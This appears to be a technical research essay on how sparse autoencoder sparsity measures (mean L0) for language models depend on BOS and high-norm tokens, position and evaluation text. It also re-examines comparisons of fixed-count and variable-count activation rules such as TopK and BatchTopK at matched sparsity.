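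Mean L0 is the sum of the latents' firing rates, so this latent contributes about 0.3 to it. With sequences of 64 tokens, a latent that fired only at the first position would contribute 1/64, or about 0.016. Nearly all of this latent's contribution therefore comes from later tokens, which it has no evident role in describing.

### High-norm tokens after the first position

Massive activations also occur later in a sequence. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) examines all eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." in a set of models. Pronounced massive activations appear mainly on "Summer" and the first period, which both act as attention sinks, while tokens that don't act as sinks have none.

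How common these later tokens are depends on the model. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* measures this indirectly through the first principal component (PC1), the direction along which activation vectors vary most. A few very large vectors that point the same way can account for almost all the variance. If PC1's share of the variance falls sharply without the first position, the very large vectors were mostly at that position. The table gives PC1's share in middle layers, on sequences of up to 128 tokens.

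| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

Leaving out the first position removes the dominant direction (PC1) in GPT-2, and in Llama when the input has a BOS token. The direction remains in Pythia and Qwen, so other tokens in those models must also have very large vectors. When BOS is removed from the input, PC1 still dominates Llama's later tokens, but it almost disappears as a dominant direction in Gemma.

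The same paper also counts high-norm tokens directly, which make up 1.40 percent of tokens in GPT-2, 1.88 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B and 2.87 percent in Pythia-1.4B. Its validation sequences averaged about 70 tokens, so one high-norm token per sequence would be about 1.4 percent. The GPT-2 figure matches that rate, and the Pythia figure implies roughly two per sequence.

On these tokens, about 63 of the active latents in TopK dictionaries with $k = 64$ had directions partly aligned with PC1, by the loose criterion of a squared cosine of at least 0.01. On ordinary tokens, the number was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia, but 27 in Qwen.

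One latent pointing along PC1 could reproduce that component. Several partly aligned latents can too, if their other components cancel. For example, directions $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, each with an activation of 5, add up to $(8, 0)$. TopK doesn't penalize using two latents instead of one, as long as the total stays within $k$. The 63 latents therefore don't show that high-norm tokens are complex. A fixed count requires a full set of active latents on nearly every token, and the dictionary has learned to combine them to reproduce the PC1 component.

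### How much BOS can save

Bussmann and colleagues present the low count on BOS as an example of the advantage of BatchTopK, since it leaves more latents for tokens that carry more information. The number it frees is small. Suppose a dictionary has a mean L0 of $k$ on sequences of $T$ tokens, and uses $b$ latents on BOS. The other tokens then average

$$k + \frac{k-b}{T-1}$$

With $k = 32$, $T = 128$ and $b = 1$, this is $32 + 31/127$, or 32.24. Even a dictionary that used no latents on BOS could raise the average on the other tokens by only 0.8 percent. This maximum increase is 1.6 percent for sequences of 64 tokens and 0.1 percent for 1,024.

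An extra 0.24 latents should barely improve the reconstruction. In the GPT-2 experiments of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, doubling $k$ from 32 to 64 reduced unexplained variance by 19 percent. If small increases in $k$ reduce error at a similar rate, going from 32 to 32.24 would reduce it by about 0.2 percent. Any substantial advantage of variable counts must therefore come from differences among the other 127 tokens, or from how the selection rule changes training.

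High-norm tokens can do more harm by affecting the directions a dictionary learns. The same researchers removed the PC1 component from each vector before encoding it, then added it back to the reconstruction. To keep the comparison fair, they reduced $k$ from 64 to 63 and counted the PC1 component as the 64th number. Error outside PC1 fell by 1.7 percent in GPT-2 and by 38 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B.

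None of this gain came from moving latents between tokens, because these were TopK dictionaries. In the version that kept $k$ at 64, about 84 percent of GPT-2's improvement was on ordinary tokens. Handling the dominant direction separately seems to leave the dictionary freer to represent everything else. Variable counts alone don't separate out that direction, so high-norm tokens may still distort the dictionary even when the count on BOS is low.

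### Which tokens enter the mean

Researchers disagree about whether to include these tokens. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) excluded BOS, end-of-sequence (EOS) and padding tokens when training *Gemma Scope*, a collection of JumpReLU dictionaries for Gemma 2. They also excluded special tokens from every evaluation metric, including mean L0. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) also excludes BOS and padding tokens. The Qwen team instead removed vectors with extreme norms when training *Qwen-Scope*, but did not publish its cutoff.

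| Source | Treatment of the first position and high-norm tokens |
|---|---|
| Bussmann and colleagues | Include BOS, with rescaled vectors |
| Ayonrinde | Includes BOS, with vectors scaled to length 1 |
| Gao and colleagues | Include the first position, with vectors scaled to length 1 |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Exclude BOS, EOS and padding from training and metrics |
| *Gemma Scope 2* | Excludes start, end and padding tokens |
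| *Qwen-Scope* | Excludes extreme norms from training |

These rules remove different tokens. A norm filter removes a period with a massive activation, but excluding special tokens does not. Excluding position zero can also differ from excluding special tokens, as the Gemma-2-2B results show. Rescaling keeps every token but stops the longest vectors from dominating the training loss.

Excluding BOS from training and evaluation makes sense, because a vector that never changes reveals little about how a model represents text, and including it can raise a dictionary's reconstruction score just for reproducing a constant. But Gemma Scope's mean L0 doesn't show how its dictionaries behave on BOS. Lieberum and colleagues divided all vectors by the same fixed number before training, so BOS stays just as long relative to the rest. Anyone who runs a dictionary on a whole prompt, including BOS, is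 applying it to a kind of vector it wasn't trained on.

Reconstruction can fail badly when high-norm tokens are left out of training. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* compares ordinary TopK dictionaries with ones trained without any vector more than ten times the median length. On GPT-2, the filtered dictionaries did slightly better on tokens below the cutoff, where unexplained variance fell from 0.094 to 0.093. On all tokens, it rose from 0.004 to 3.53, which is far worse than always predicting the average vector. The model's prediction loss with the reconstruction in place rose from 4.11 to 5.32.

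TopK held the count at 64 throughout, so the failure showed up only as error. In a dictionary with fixed thresholds, such as JumpReLU, the count could also rise, because a BOS vector with a very large norm could push thousands of latents over their thresholds even if each matched it only slightly.

Suppose such a dictionary averages 32 active latents per token outside BOS and activates 5,000 on BOS. The table compares its mean L0 with that of a dictionary that has learned to use one latent on BOS.

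| Sequence length | Mean L0 without BOS | With one latent on BOS | With 5,000 latents on BOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 32 | 31.5 | 109.6 |
| 128 | 32 | 31.8 | 70.8 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 32.0 | 36.9 |

With sequences of 128 tokens, the 5,000 latents active on BOS add about 39 to the mean, although the dictionary's behavior on the other 127 tokens is unchanged. If the dictionary has learned BOS, including it changes the mean by less than 2 percent even at 64 tokens. A published mean L0 of 71 could describe a dictionary that uses about 71 latents on ordinary text, or one that uses 32 and fails on BOS. Reporting the BOS count separately would distinguish the two.

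The same choices also affect measured fidelity. For one *Qwen-Scope* dictionary at layer 18 of Qwen3-8B, with $k = 100$, unexplained variance was 0.149 on all tokens and 0.277 after a filter removed vectors more than five times the median length. The filter excluded only 0.82 percent of tokens, or about one per 128-token sequence. Including those tokens lowered unexplained variance because their very long vectors add so much variance to the baseline. At layer 7, with $k = 50$, filtering instead reduced unexplained variance from 1.02 to 0.240.

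The cutoff can also affect unexplained variance. At layer 30, again with $k = 50$, unexplained variance was 0.074 with a cutoff of 20 times the median, which removed nothing, and 0.284 with a cutoff of five times the median.

Sequence length changes these figures even without an exclusion rule, because shorter sequences contain a larger share of first positions. One released TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, with $k = 32$, explained 97.6 percent of the variance in 128-token sequences, 93.7 percent in 512-token sequences, and 88.1 percent when documents were packed into 2,049-token sequences. The unexplained share of the variance outside PC1 changed much less, falling from 0.194 to 0.189 and then 0.178. On a frontier plot, the three explained-variance figures would place this one dictionary at three different levels of quality for the same mean L0.

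Mean L0 can differ between measurements that exclude the same tokens. When Gemma Scope dictionaries were measured again on 128-token sequences from Wikipedia, still without special tokens, some values hardly changed. One dictionary with a published mean L0 of 82 averaged 81.5. Another, for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, averaged 88.8, compared with a published value of 75. The original measurements used 1,024-token sequences of text resembling Gemma's training data, so both the kind of text and the range of positions differed.

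## How counts vary with position and context

Tokens after the first also differ from one another. Gao and colleagues found that, in sequences of 64 tokens, their fixed-count dictionaries reconstructed later tokens less accurately than earlier ones. They suggest that vectors at later positions contain more features. If so, a variable-count dictionary should use more latents on later tokens, and its mean L0 should depend on the length of the evaluation sequences.

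### Why error rises along a sequence

Gao and colleagues measured error, which can rise without any increase in the number of features. They scaled every vector to length 1, which rules out longer vectors as the cause. But error at a fixed count also depends on how evenly a vector's squared length is divided among its features. Suppose two tokens each contain four features at right angles. On one token the features account for 85, 5, 5 and 5 percent of the squared length, and on the other for 25 percent each. With $k = 2$, the best reconstruction leaves an error of 0.10 on the first and 0.50 on the second.

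Early positions may also be easier because their vectors often recur in training. A vector depends only on its own token and the ones before it, so a vocabulary of $V$ tokens allows at most $V$ possible vectors at the first position after BOS, $V^2$ at the second and $V^3$ at the third. Later in a text, almost every vector is new. Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, point out that training therefore repeats the vectors of common short phrases far more often than others, and that dictionaries come close to memorizing them.

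Other measurements don't show a steady rise. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues found that reconstruction loss rises and then flattens after about 100 tokens in dictionaries trained on attention outputs. In those trained on feed-forward outputs, it peaks near the tenth token and then declines slightly. Attention and feed-forward outputs hold only what one block adds, whereas Gao and colleagues used the running total, so the results don't directly contradict each other. For the Pythia-160M dictionary described earlier, which also used the running total, unexplained variance outside the dominant direction fell slightly with longer sequences.

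Gemma Scope's error curves are also weak evidence about counts. Its JumpReLU dictionaries can activate more latents on a harder token, so the error could stay flat while the count rises.

The best support for the hypothesis comes from an experiment in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, which uses standard dictionaries for Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The experiment adds to each reconstruction a weighted copy of the latent activations from some number of tokens earlier. This removes part of the remaining error on held-out text, but less of it as the gap between the tokens grows. Activations from shuffled documents don't reduce the error. Standard dictionaries therefore leave out some content that carries over from earlier tokens, and there is more such content to carry over late in a document. However, the experiment doesn't separate early from late positions. A direct test would set a target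 error and count how many latents are needed to reach it at each position.

### Dimensionality and the number of latents

Lubana and colleagues approached the question through the activations themselves. They ran Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on text from the Pile, a large mixed collection, and compared the vectors that different texts produce at the same position. After scaling each vector to length 1, they estimated an effective number of dimensions:

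$$d_{\text{eff}}(t) = \frac{1}{\text{mean of } (x_i \cdot x_j)^2 \text{ over pairs of different texts at position } t}$$

The result is 1 if all the texts produce the same vector and 100 if their vectors spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. In both models this number rises steadily with position. As a control, Lubana and colleagues shuffled the positions within each text. The number then stayed nearly constant, as it had to, because shuffling gives every position the same mixture of early and late vectors. The control still confirms that the rise comes from position and not from the estimator.

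$d_{\text{eff}}$ describes a collection of texts, while the per-token count describes one vector, so either can change without the other. The conclusion Lubana and colleagues draw from $d_{\text{eff}}$, that the number of concepts needed to explain a vector changes with context, therefore doesn't follow.

| Vectors at one position | Latents per token | $d_{\text{eff}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| Every text uses the same latent | 1 | 1 |
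| Each text uses one of 100 perpendicular latents | 1 | 100 |
| Every text uses the same ten latents with the same strengths | 10 | 1 |

From the first row to the second, the dimensionality rises a hundredfold while the count stays at 1. In Lubana and colleagues' derivation, $d_{\text{eff}}$ depends on each feature's average energy across texts, so it does not show how many features occur together on a token, and neither does mean L0.

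A component common to all texts also limits the estimate. If one direction accounts for a share $s$ of every vector's squared length, $d_{\text{eff}}$ cannot exceed $1/s^2$. This limit is 4 when the share is one half and 100 when it is one tenth. A common component that fades over the first part of a text could therefore produce a large rise in $d_{\text{eff}}$ even if every token had the same number of features.

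Lubana and colleagues' alternative to the standard dictionary predicts part of each activation vector from earlier tokens and encodes that part separately. The codes for the predicted part have an effective rank of only 20 to 30, about a hundredth of their average number of nonzero entries.

Lubana and colleagues projected each token's vector onto the space spanned by the vectors before it, and found that 500 earlier tokens could account for up to 80 percent of its variance. Some overlap is inevitable, since 500 vectors can span more than a fifth of the 2,304 dimensions in Gemma-2-2B. Still, much of a late token's vector seems to repeat its context. A standard dictionary encodes each token separately, so it has to use latents for the repeated content every time.

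### Latents that track position

Some latents respond to position. In dictionaries for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues found that the two most frequently active latents were always the same pair. One is more active later in the sequence and fires on about 40 percent of tokens. The other is more active toward the start, except at the first position, and fires on about 35 percent. Together they add about 0.75 to mean L0. Since one becomes less active as the other becomes more active, their combined contribution may change little along the sequence.

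Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, studied latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens, mainly in Gemma Scope's dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. On 5,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens, they measured how strongly the activation vectors align with each latent's direction, and correlated this alignment with the distance from the start of the input, the last newline and the last period. They counted a latent as tracking position if its rank correlation with one of these distances was above 0.4 or below −0.4. Latents that track position within a sentence or paragraph are prominent before layer 10, while those that track position in the whole input appear throughout the model.

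Most latents that are active on more than 30 percent of tokens have a partner whose encoder and decoder directions are both nearly opposite to their own. Latent activations can't be negative, so the dictionary needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative. Usually at most one of the pair can be active on a given token. If each is active on half of all tokens and they never overlap, the pair adds exactly 1 to every token's count. Two unrelated latents with the same firing rates would add 0, 1 or 2.

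These latents can make up a noticeable part of the count. At layer 25, the model's last, Sun and colleagues found 21 frequent latents that promote or suppress next tokens starting with a particular letter. These were 20 percent of the layer's frequent latents, which implies a total of about 105. Each frequent latent fires on more than a tenth of tokens, so together they contribute more than 10 to mean L0. The last two layers have more frequent latents than the middle layers, so the contribution elsewhere is probably smaller.

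Latents that are active on nearly every token make the total count vary less, proportionally, than the count of the other latents. Suppose 10 latents are active on every token, while 20 content-specific latents are active on one token and 40 on another. The content-specific count doubles, but the total only rises from 30 to 50. A TopK dictionary with $k = 30$ would have about 20 latents left for content on both tokens.

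The frequent latents seem to reflect something real in the model. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by these latents from the activations and trained a new dictionary on what remained, it learned far fewer frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents had no comparable effect. However, the researchers could explain fewer than half of the frequent latents, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of rarer features.

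Other positional latents are confined to one part of the sequence. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes a latent in a GPT-2 small dictionary that fires on 6 to 38 percent of tokens in the first 40 positions and almost never later. If it fired on an average of 20 percent of tokens in those positions, it would add 0.125 to mean L0 on 64-token sequences but only 0.008 on 1,024-token sequences.

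### Latents that stay active

A latent for a topic or a style may stay active over many tokens, which should make the counts at neighboring tokens more similar. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) measures how long these runs of activity last, using the 1,000 latents in each layer that are active on the most tokens. For a typical latent, 5 to 11 percent of runs are followed by a gap of only one token before the latent fires again.

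Many of these gaps may come from the activation rule. Under JumpReLU, a latent close to its threshold can drop below it for one token. Under TopK, a latent can also drop out because others become stronger, even if its own activation hasn't changed. Some of the variation in count between neighboring tokens in a JumpReLU dictionary may therefore come from borderline activations rather than changes in the content.

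*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* builds the persistence into the dictionary by giving each latent a stored state, which is a weighted average of its previous state and its new activation on the current token. Each latent has its own learned weight on the previous state. When that weight is near 0, the state follows the current token, and when it is near 1, the state fades slowly. The decoder uses the states, but the sparsity rule limits only the new activations.

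About 22 latents per token have a new activation, while 400 to 500 have a nonzero state. Many of these states may be small remnants of earlier activations. When the researchers restricted the decoder to 20 entries per token, reconstruction stayed within the range of the standard dictionaries. A mean L0 of 22 is therefore a reasonable indication of how many entries the decoder needs, but it leaves out most of those it normally receives. Both figures are averages over positions, so they don't show whether the count grows over the course of a text.

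### Counts by type of token

Few published results break down per-token counts by position, token type, domain, language or surprisal (how unexpected a token is given the text before it). The clearest direct result concerns token frequency. Dooms and Wilhelm fed single tokens and short phrases, each preceded by BOS, to GPT-2 small and examined a public set of ReLU dictionaries. Tokens that were more common in web text activated fewer latents and had lower reconstruction error.

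They attribute this to the dictionary having dedicated latents for the most common tokens, while rarer tokens are reconstructed from shared latents. They estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the latents mainly reconstruct common single tokens. A low count may therefore reflect how often a token appeared in the dictionary's training data, and a rare word could need more latents without being more complex to the language model.

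To separate the two, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the dictionary a lookup table with one learned vector per vocabulary token, and the decoder adds the current token's vector to its reconstruction. On layer 8 of GPT-2 small, dictionaries with the table matched the reconstruction quality of ordinary ones while using about 25 percent fewer active latents. The table's vector doesn't count toward L0, but it is only one vector per token, so ordinary dictionaries seem to use a substantial share of their active latents to represent the current token's identity.

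The result may not carry over to running text. By this account, common function words such as "the" should have low counts, but in the middle of a document their vectors also contain context. Frequency also differs from surprisal, because a common word can be unexpected and a rare name becomes predictable once a text has used it several times.

Grammatical type affects which latents fire, but its effect on their number is less clear. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* divides latents into five equal groups by how slowly their states fade, and compares how often each group fires on six types of token. The measure for group $q$ and token type $c$ is

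$$U_{q,c} = \frac{\Pr(\text{type } c \mid \text{a latent in } q \text{ fires})}{\Pr(\text{type } c)} = \frac{\text{mean count from } q \text{ on type } c}{\text{mean count from } q \text{ on all tokens}}$$

The second expression follows from Bayes' rule and shows that the measure is a relative count. The faster groups fire more than their average on nouns, and the slower groups fire more than theirs on punctuation and conjunctions. The total count on a noun depends on how much each group contributes overall. If the slow latents lose about as many activations on nouns as the fast ones gain, the total barely changes.

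Sun and colleagues found a similar exchange within a single pair of latents at layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B. One fires on words that carry much of the meaning, and the other on proper nouns and function words such as "the" and "in". When one replaces the other, the number of active latents stays the same. For many frequent latents in early layers, knowing whether a token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb predicts fairly well whether the latent fires.

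A part of speech can also need many latents in the dictionary without needing many on each token. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, ranked latents in a dictionary for Llama-3-8B by how well they identify each part of speech. They then found the smallest group from the top of each ranking such that 95 percent of the relevant tokens activated at least one latent in the group. Group size varied substantially between parts of speech. Nouns might need a large group because different nouns activate different latents, even if each noun activates only one.

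The available evidence on how kinds of text differ is again about error. Lubana and colleagues trained a TopK dictionary for Gemma-2-2B on a billion tokens from the Pile. It explained 78 percent of the variance on web text, 75 percent on code and 71 percent on simple stories. This ranking doesn't follow any obvious idea of complexity, since the plainly written stories came last. The dictionary may have seen little text of that kind in training. Vectors from stories may also vary less, in which case the same error would be a larger share of their variance.

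### Text longer than the training sequences

Dictionaries can fail at positions that were absent from their training data. GPT-2 small represents each position with a learned vector, which it adds to the token's vector. In one ReLU dictionary trained on this sum, about 50 of 24,576 latents track position. The first few positions have their own latents, while later positions share latents that cover a range.

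This dictionary was trained on sequences of 128 tokens, and its error rises sharply beyond that length. Positional latents respond as if the tokens were much earlier in the text, and other latents fire on the wrong tokens. For example, a latent for arrows such as "->" fires on the word fragment "leep". The encoder learned to separate its latents only in the presence of the first 128 position vectors, and later position vectors overlap with unrelated latents.

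False activations raise the count in a ReLU or JumpReLU dictionary. In a TopK dictionary they replace correct ones, so the count stays the same and the problem shows up only in the reconstruction error. Most current language models don't add learned position vectors, and dictionaries for Pythia, which encodes position by rotating vectors inside its attention blocks, don't appear to break down in this way.

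*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* applies a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 small to other layers, which is a more extreme case of unfamiliar input. One latent that fires on 1 to 3 percent of tokens at layer 8 fires on 84 to 99 percent at layer 10. This alone would add more than 0.8 to mean L0 if the other latents kept their usual rates. Unexplained variance rises from 0.14 to 1.38, so the reconstruction is worse than always predicting the average vector.

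### How evaluation text changes mean L0

Divide an evaluation set into groups of tokens, for example by position or domain. If $q_c$ is the share of tokens in group $c$ and $L_c$ is their average count, then

$$\text{mean } L_0 = \sum_c q_c L_c$$

In a TopK dictionary, the mean count $L_c$ equals $k$ for every kind of token $c$, so the overall mean is $k$ whatever the mixture of tokens. With fixed thresholds, a different mixture can change the overall mean even if every $L_c$ stays the same. For example, if a JumpReLU dictionary averages 20 active latents over the first 64 positions and 36 after that, its overall mean depends on the share of tokens from each range.

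| Sequence length | Mean L0, JumpReLU | Mean L0, TopK with $k = 28$ |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 20 | 28 |
| 128 | 28 | 28 |
| 1,024 | 35 | 28 |

If a researcher matched the two dictionaries' mean L0 on 128-token sequences and then compared them on 1,024-token sequences, JumpReLU would average 25 percent more active latents per token than TopK. On 64-token sequences, TopK would have the advantage of more active latents.

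More or fewer latents can also pass the thresholds on a given kind of token if its activations change, as they do beyond the training length. Real shifts can involve both effects. The mean L0 of the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B rose when it was measured again on shorter sequences of different text. Shorter sequences should lower mean L0 if later tokens use more latents, so either the change of text outweighed that effect or this dictionary doesn't use more latents on later tokens.

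BatchTopK averages $k$ active latents per token on any text while it selects across a batch, but once it switches to a fixed threshold, its mean can drift, as JumpReLU's does. In *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, every dictionary had a training budget of $k = 20$. On Pythia-160M, the ordinary BatchTopK dictionary then averaged 19.0 active latents per token, while the persistent one averaged 22.3 new activations, 17 percent more.

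## Experiments that compare fixed and variable counts at equal mean L0

The result of a comparison between fixed and variable counts depends on how closely researchers match mean L0, because 9 percent more active latents can improve reconstruction more than a change of activation rule does. Most researchers also train a separate dictionary with each rule, so the learned directions differ as well as the counts. Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by running a single trained dictionary with both fixed and variable counts, and saw no gain from letting the count vary.

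### Dictionaries trained separately with each rule

Bussmann and colleagues trained TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries on layer 8 of GPT-2 small and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with $k$ at 16, 32 and 64. Every run used a billion tokens of web text, with the same learning rate, batch size and auxiliary loss for reviving dead latents (latents that have stopped firing). With 12,288 latents on GPT-2 and 16,384 on Gemma, BatchTopK had lower normalized error than TopK at every $k$, and its reconstructions raised the language model's loss by less. BatchTopK also mostly outperformed TopK on GPT-2 at $k = 32$ with dictionaries of 3,072 to 24,576 latents.

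This design controls most of the factors it can, but a single learning rate may suit one rule better than the other. Bussmann and colleagues also do not report repeating the runs with different random seeds.

Bussmann and colleagues also compared BatchTopK with JumpReLU. On GPT-2, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error and did less harm to the model's predictions at every $k$. On Gemma, it had lower reconstruction error at every $k$ but did less harm to predictions only at $k = 16$. Both methods vary the count, so these comparisons don't test whether a variable count helps. Once BatchTopK switches to its global threshold, it is a JumpReLU dictionary in which all latents share one threshold. The two differ in how training sets the thresholds, and the team trained JumpReLU without the auxiliary loss.

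Later comparisons of these two rules also disagree. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) compared them on dictionaries trained on a billion tokens at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The rules behaved similarly at low mean L0, but at high mean L0 JumpReLU was much better at sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a labeled concept. The paper suggests this is because JumpReLU can hold each latent's threshold near its own correct value. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial data with known features, with five seeds at each mean L0 from 15 to 45, and found the two rules roughly equal in reconstruction and the quality of their latents. Two dictionaries with variable counts can therefore differ noticeably at the same mean L0, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the variable count when one of them beats TopK.

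Mutual Choice selects latents much as BatchTopK does, and Ayonrinde compared it with TopK on layer 6 of GPT-2 small. At equal sparsity, Mutual Choice dictionaries recovered more of the language model's loss than TopK dictionaries, as did dictionaries trained with Mutual Choice and then fine-tuned with Feature Choice. However, Mutual Choice training included an extra auxiliary loss for latents at risk of dying. The Feature Choice dictionaries also had a second phase of training, and Ayonrinde suggests that keeping every latent in use may account for part of their improvement. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much the variable count contributed to either result.

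Karvonen and colleagues trained dictionaries with seven rules on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with targets for mean L0 from 20 to 640. They excluded BOS tokens from the evaluation, so a low count on those tokens could not reduce BatchTopK's measured mean. On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with dictionaries of about 65,000 latents, BatchTopK recovered the most loss below a mean L0 of 100, and TopK came second. Between 100 and 500, most rules did about equally well.

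The five rules that ranked below TopK at low mean L0 all let the count vary. They included JumpReLU, a nested form of BatchTopK, and ReLU with an L1 penalty. If a variable count were the main advantage, TopK should have come last. Gao and colleagues found similar results for the rules available in 2024. TopK beat ReLU and roughly matched Gated, a variable-count rule that determines which latents are active separately from how strongly they activate. Properties such as the shrinkage caused by L1 evidently matter more than whether the count can vary.

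*Mind the Tail* (2026) reports no difference in reconstruction between TopK and BatchTopK on images. The dictionaries have 16,384 latents and encode image patches from the vision model DINOv3. Both rules use nested groups of latents.

| Rule | Mean L0 | Normalized error | Change in predictions (KL) | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 16.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 529 |
| BatchTopK | 16.04 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 230 |
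| TopK | 32.00 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 472 |
| BatchTopK | 32.12 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 191 |

BatchTopK left fewer than half as many dead latents, but its error was no lower. The errors are reported to only two decimal places, though, so the comparison could miss a difference of nearly 0.01.

### One dictionary run under both rules

Gao and colleagues took a dictionary trained with TopK and changed its activation rule but not its weights. They first kept the $k'$ largest activations on each token, then switched to keeping every activation above a fixed threshold $\theta$, which lets the count vary. They tried many values of $k'$ and $\theta$ and plotted a curve of error against mean L0 for each rule. The encoder and the directions are identical, so any gap between the curves must come from how the rules distribute active latents among tokens.

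Below the $k$ used in training, the two curves coincide. Above it, the threshold does worse than the fixed count, though both have trouble because the dictionary has overfitted to its training $k$. With a fixed count, error keeps falling slightly beyond $k$ and then rises substantially. During training, a latent outside the top $k$ contributes nothing to the main reconstruction, so its activation is barely optimized to be useful there. A low threshold probably makes this worse by letting some tokens use far more than $k$ latents.

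To reduce the overfitting, Gao and colleagues trained with two counts at once, a method they call Multi-TopK. If $\mathcal{L}(k)$ is the reconstruction error with $k$ active latents, one version of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(k) + \tfrac{1}{8}\,\mathcal{L}(4k)$$

The dictionary then reconstructs slightly worse at $k$, but its error keeps falling as more latents become active. The curves for the fixed count and the threshold are nearly identical everywhere. Ayonrinde found that Mutual Choice dictionaries also work over a wider range of counts than TopK dictionaries, since their counts already vary during training.

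Surprisingly, the threshold brings no visible gain. If directions were at right angles, each latent would reduce the error by the square of its activation, and a threshold could never do worse than a fixed count with the same mean. For example, if the largest activations are 9, 7, 6 on one token and 8, 2, 1 on another, keeping two on each reduces the error by 81 + 49 + 64 + 4 = 198. A threshold of 5 also keeps four activations, but reduces the error by 81 + 49 + 36 + 64 = 230. This advantage shrinks if the $k$-th largest activation is about the same size on every token. The result therefore suggests either that this activation varied little between tokens or that overlap between directions cancelled the benefit.

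Gao and colleagues used vectors scaled to length 1 and contexts of only 64 tokens, which made the tokens more alike than they might otherwise have been. But the scaling could also have helped the threshold, because it prevents long vectors from activating unnecessary latents.

TopK training may put the threshold at a disadvantage because it prepares a dictionary for a fixed count. Gao and colleagues' results for ReLU partly address this concern. A ReLU dictionary has variable counts throughout training, yet its two curves also coincide, so imposing a fixed count on it afterwards did no visible harm. There could still be a small effect, since a 2 percent difference in error would be hard to see on such a plot.

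### How researchers match mean L0

When the dictionaries are trained separately, a small mismatch in mean L0 can create or hide a gain of that size. Bussmann and colleagues objected to the crudest way to match, which is to train several dictionaries with different penalties and pick the one whose mean L0 is nearest the target. This can leave a large mismatch. In the ReLU runs in *Mind the Tail*, a penalty of 0.1 gave a mean L0 of 6.75, and a penalty of 0.01 gave 150.69. For a target of 32, the nearer run is the one at 6.75, but a TopK dictionary at 32 would have almost five times as many active latents.

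Tuning the penalty for each target L0 works better. Bussmann and colleagues chose JumpReLU penalties of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 for GPT-2, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 for Gemma. *SynthSAEBench* automates this with a controller that adjusts the penalty during training to reach the target.

Researchers can estimate the error at a desired mean L0 by interpolating between dictionaries with lower and higher mean L0, so no dictionary needs to have exactly that value. Gao and colleagues interpolated linearly after taking logarithms of both mean L0 and error.

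BatchTopK seems to need none of this, but its mean L0 can drift from the target once the fixed threshold is applied. *Mind the Tail* used ImageNet for both training and evaluation, and BatchTopK's mean L0 was within half a percent of its target. Larger drifts occur elsewhere and can change the outcome of a comparison.

### Recalculating a comparison at equal counts

Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *SoftSAE* to measure the effect of this drift. They introduce a dictionary that predicts how many latents each input needs, and they train TopK and BatchTopK dictionaries for comparison. The dictionaries for image embeddings from CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, have 4,096 latents each, and those for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B have 16,384.

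On CLIP, BatchTopK used 3 to 9 percent more latents than its target at every setting. Stępień and colleagues trained these dictionaries on images from CC3M but evaluated them on images from ImageNet, which may explain the excess. On Gemma, BatchTopK used 3 to 6 percent fewer latents than its target.

At a target of 140 on CLIP, BatchTopK explained 0.943 of the variance and TopK explained 0.933. That looks like a gain of 0.010, but BatchTopK had a mean L0 of 152.8. The next TopK dictionary, at $k = 180$, explained 0.955. A straight line between the two TopK results gives an estimate for a TopK dictionary with 152.8 active latents:

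$$0.933 + \frac{152.8 - 140}{180 - 140} \times (0.955 - 0.933) \approx 0.940$$

About 0.003 of the gain remains, so the extra latents account for most of the original difference.

Even a gain of 0.003 is probably an overestimate, because linear interpolation understates TopK's FVE. Each additional latent improves FVE by less than the one before, so a straight line between two points on TopK's curve lies below the curve. Interpolating logarithms, as Gao and colleagues do, gives TopK an FVE of 0.9417 at the same point, which reduces the gain to 0.0013. That method probably overstates TopK's FVE here, because on logarithmic axes TopK's error falls faster as mean L0 rises. The actual gain should lie between the two estimates.

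The table applies both corrections to every setting. A gain is BatchTopK's FVE minus TopK's.

| Model | Target | BatchTopK's mean L0 | Gain at equal target | Gain at equal mean L0, linear | Gain at equal mean L0, logarithmic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 60 | 61.9 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| CLIP | 100 | 108.3 | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.000 |
| CLIP | 140 | 152.8 | 0.010 | 0.003 | 0.001 |
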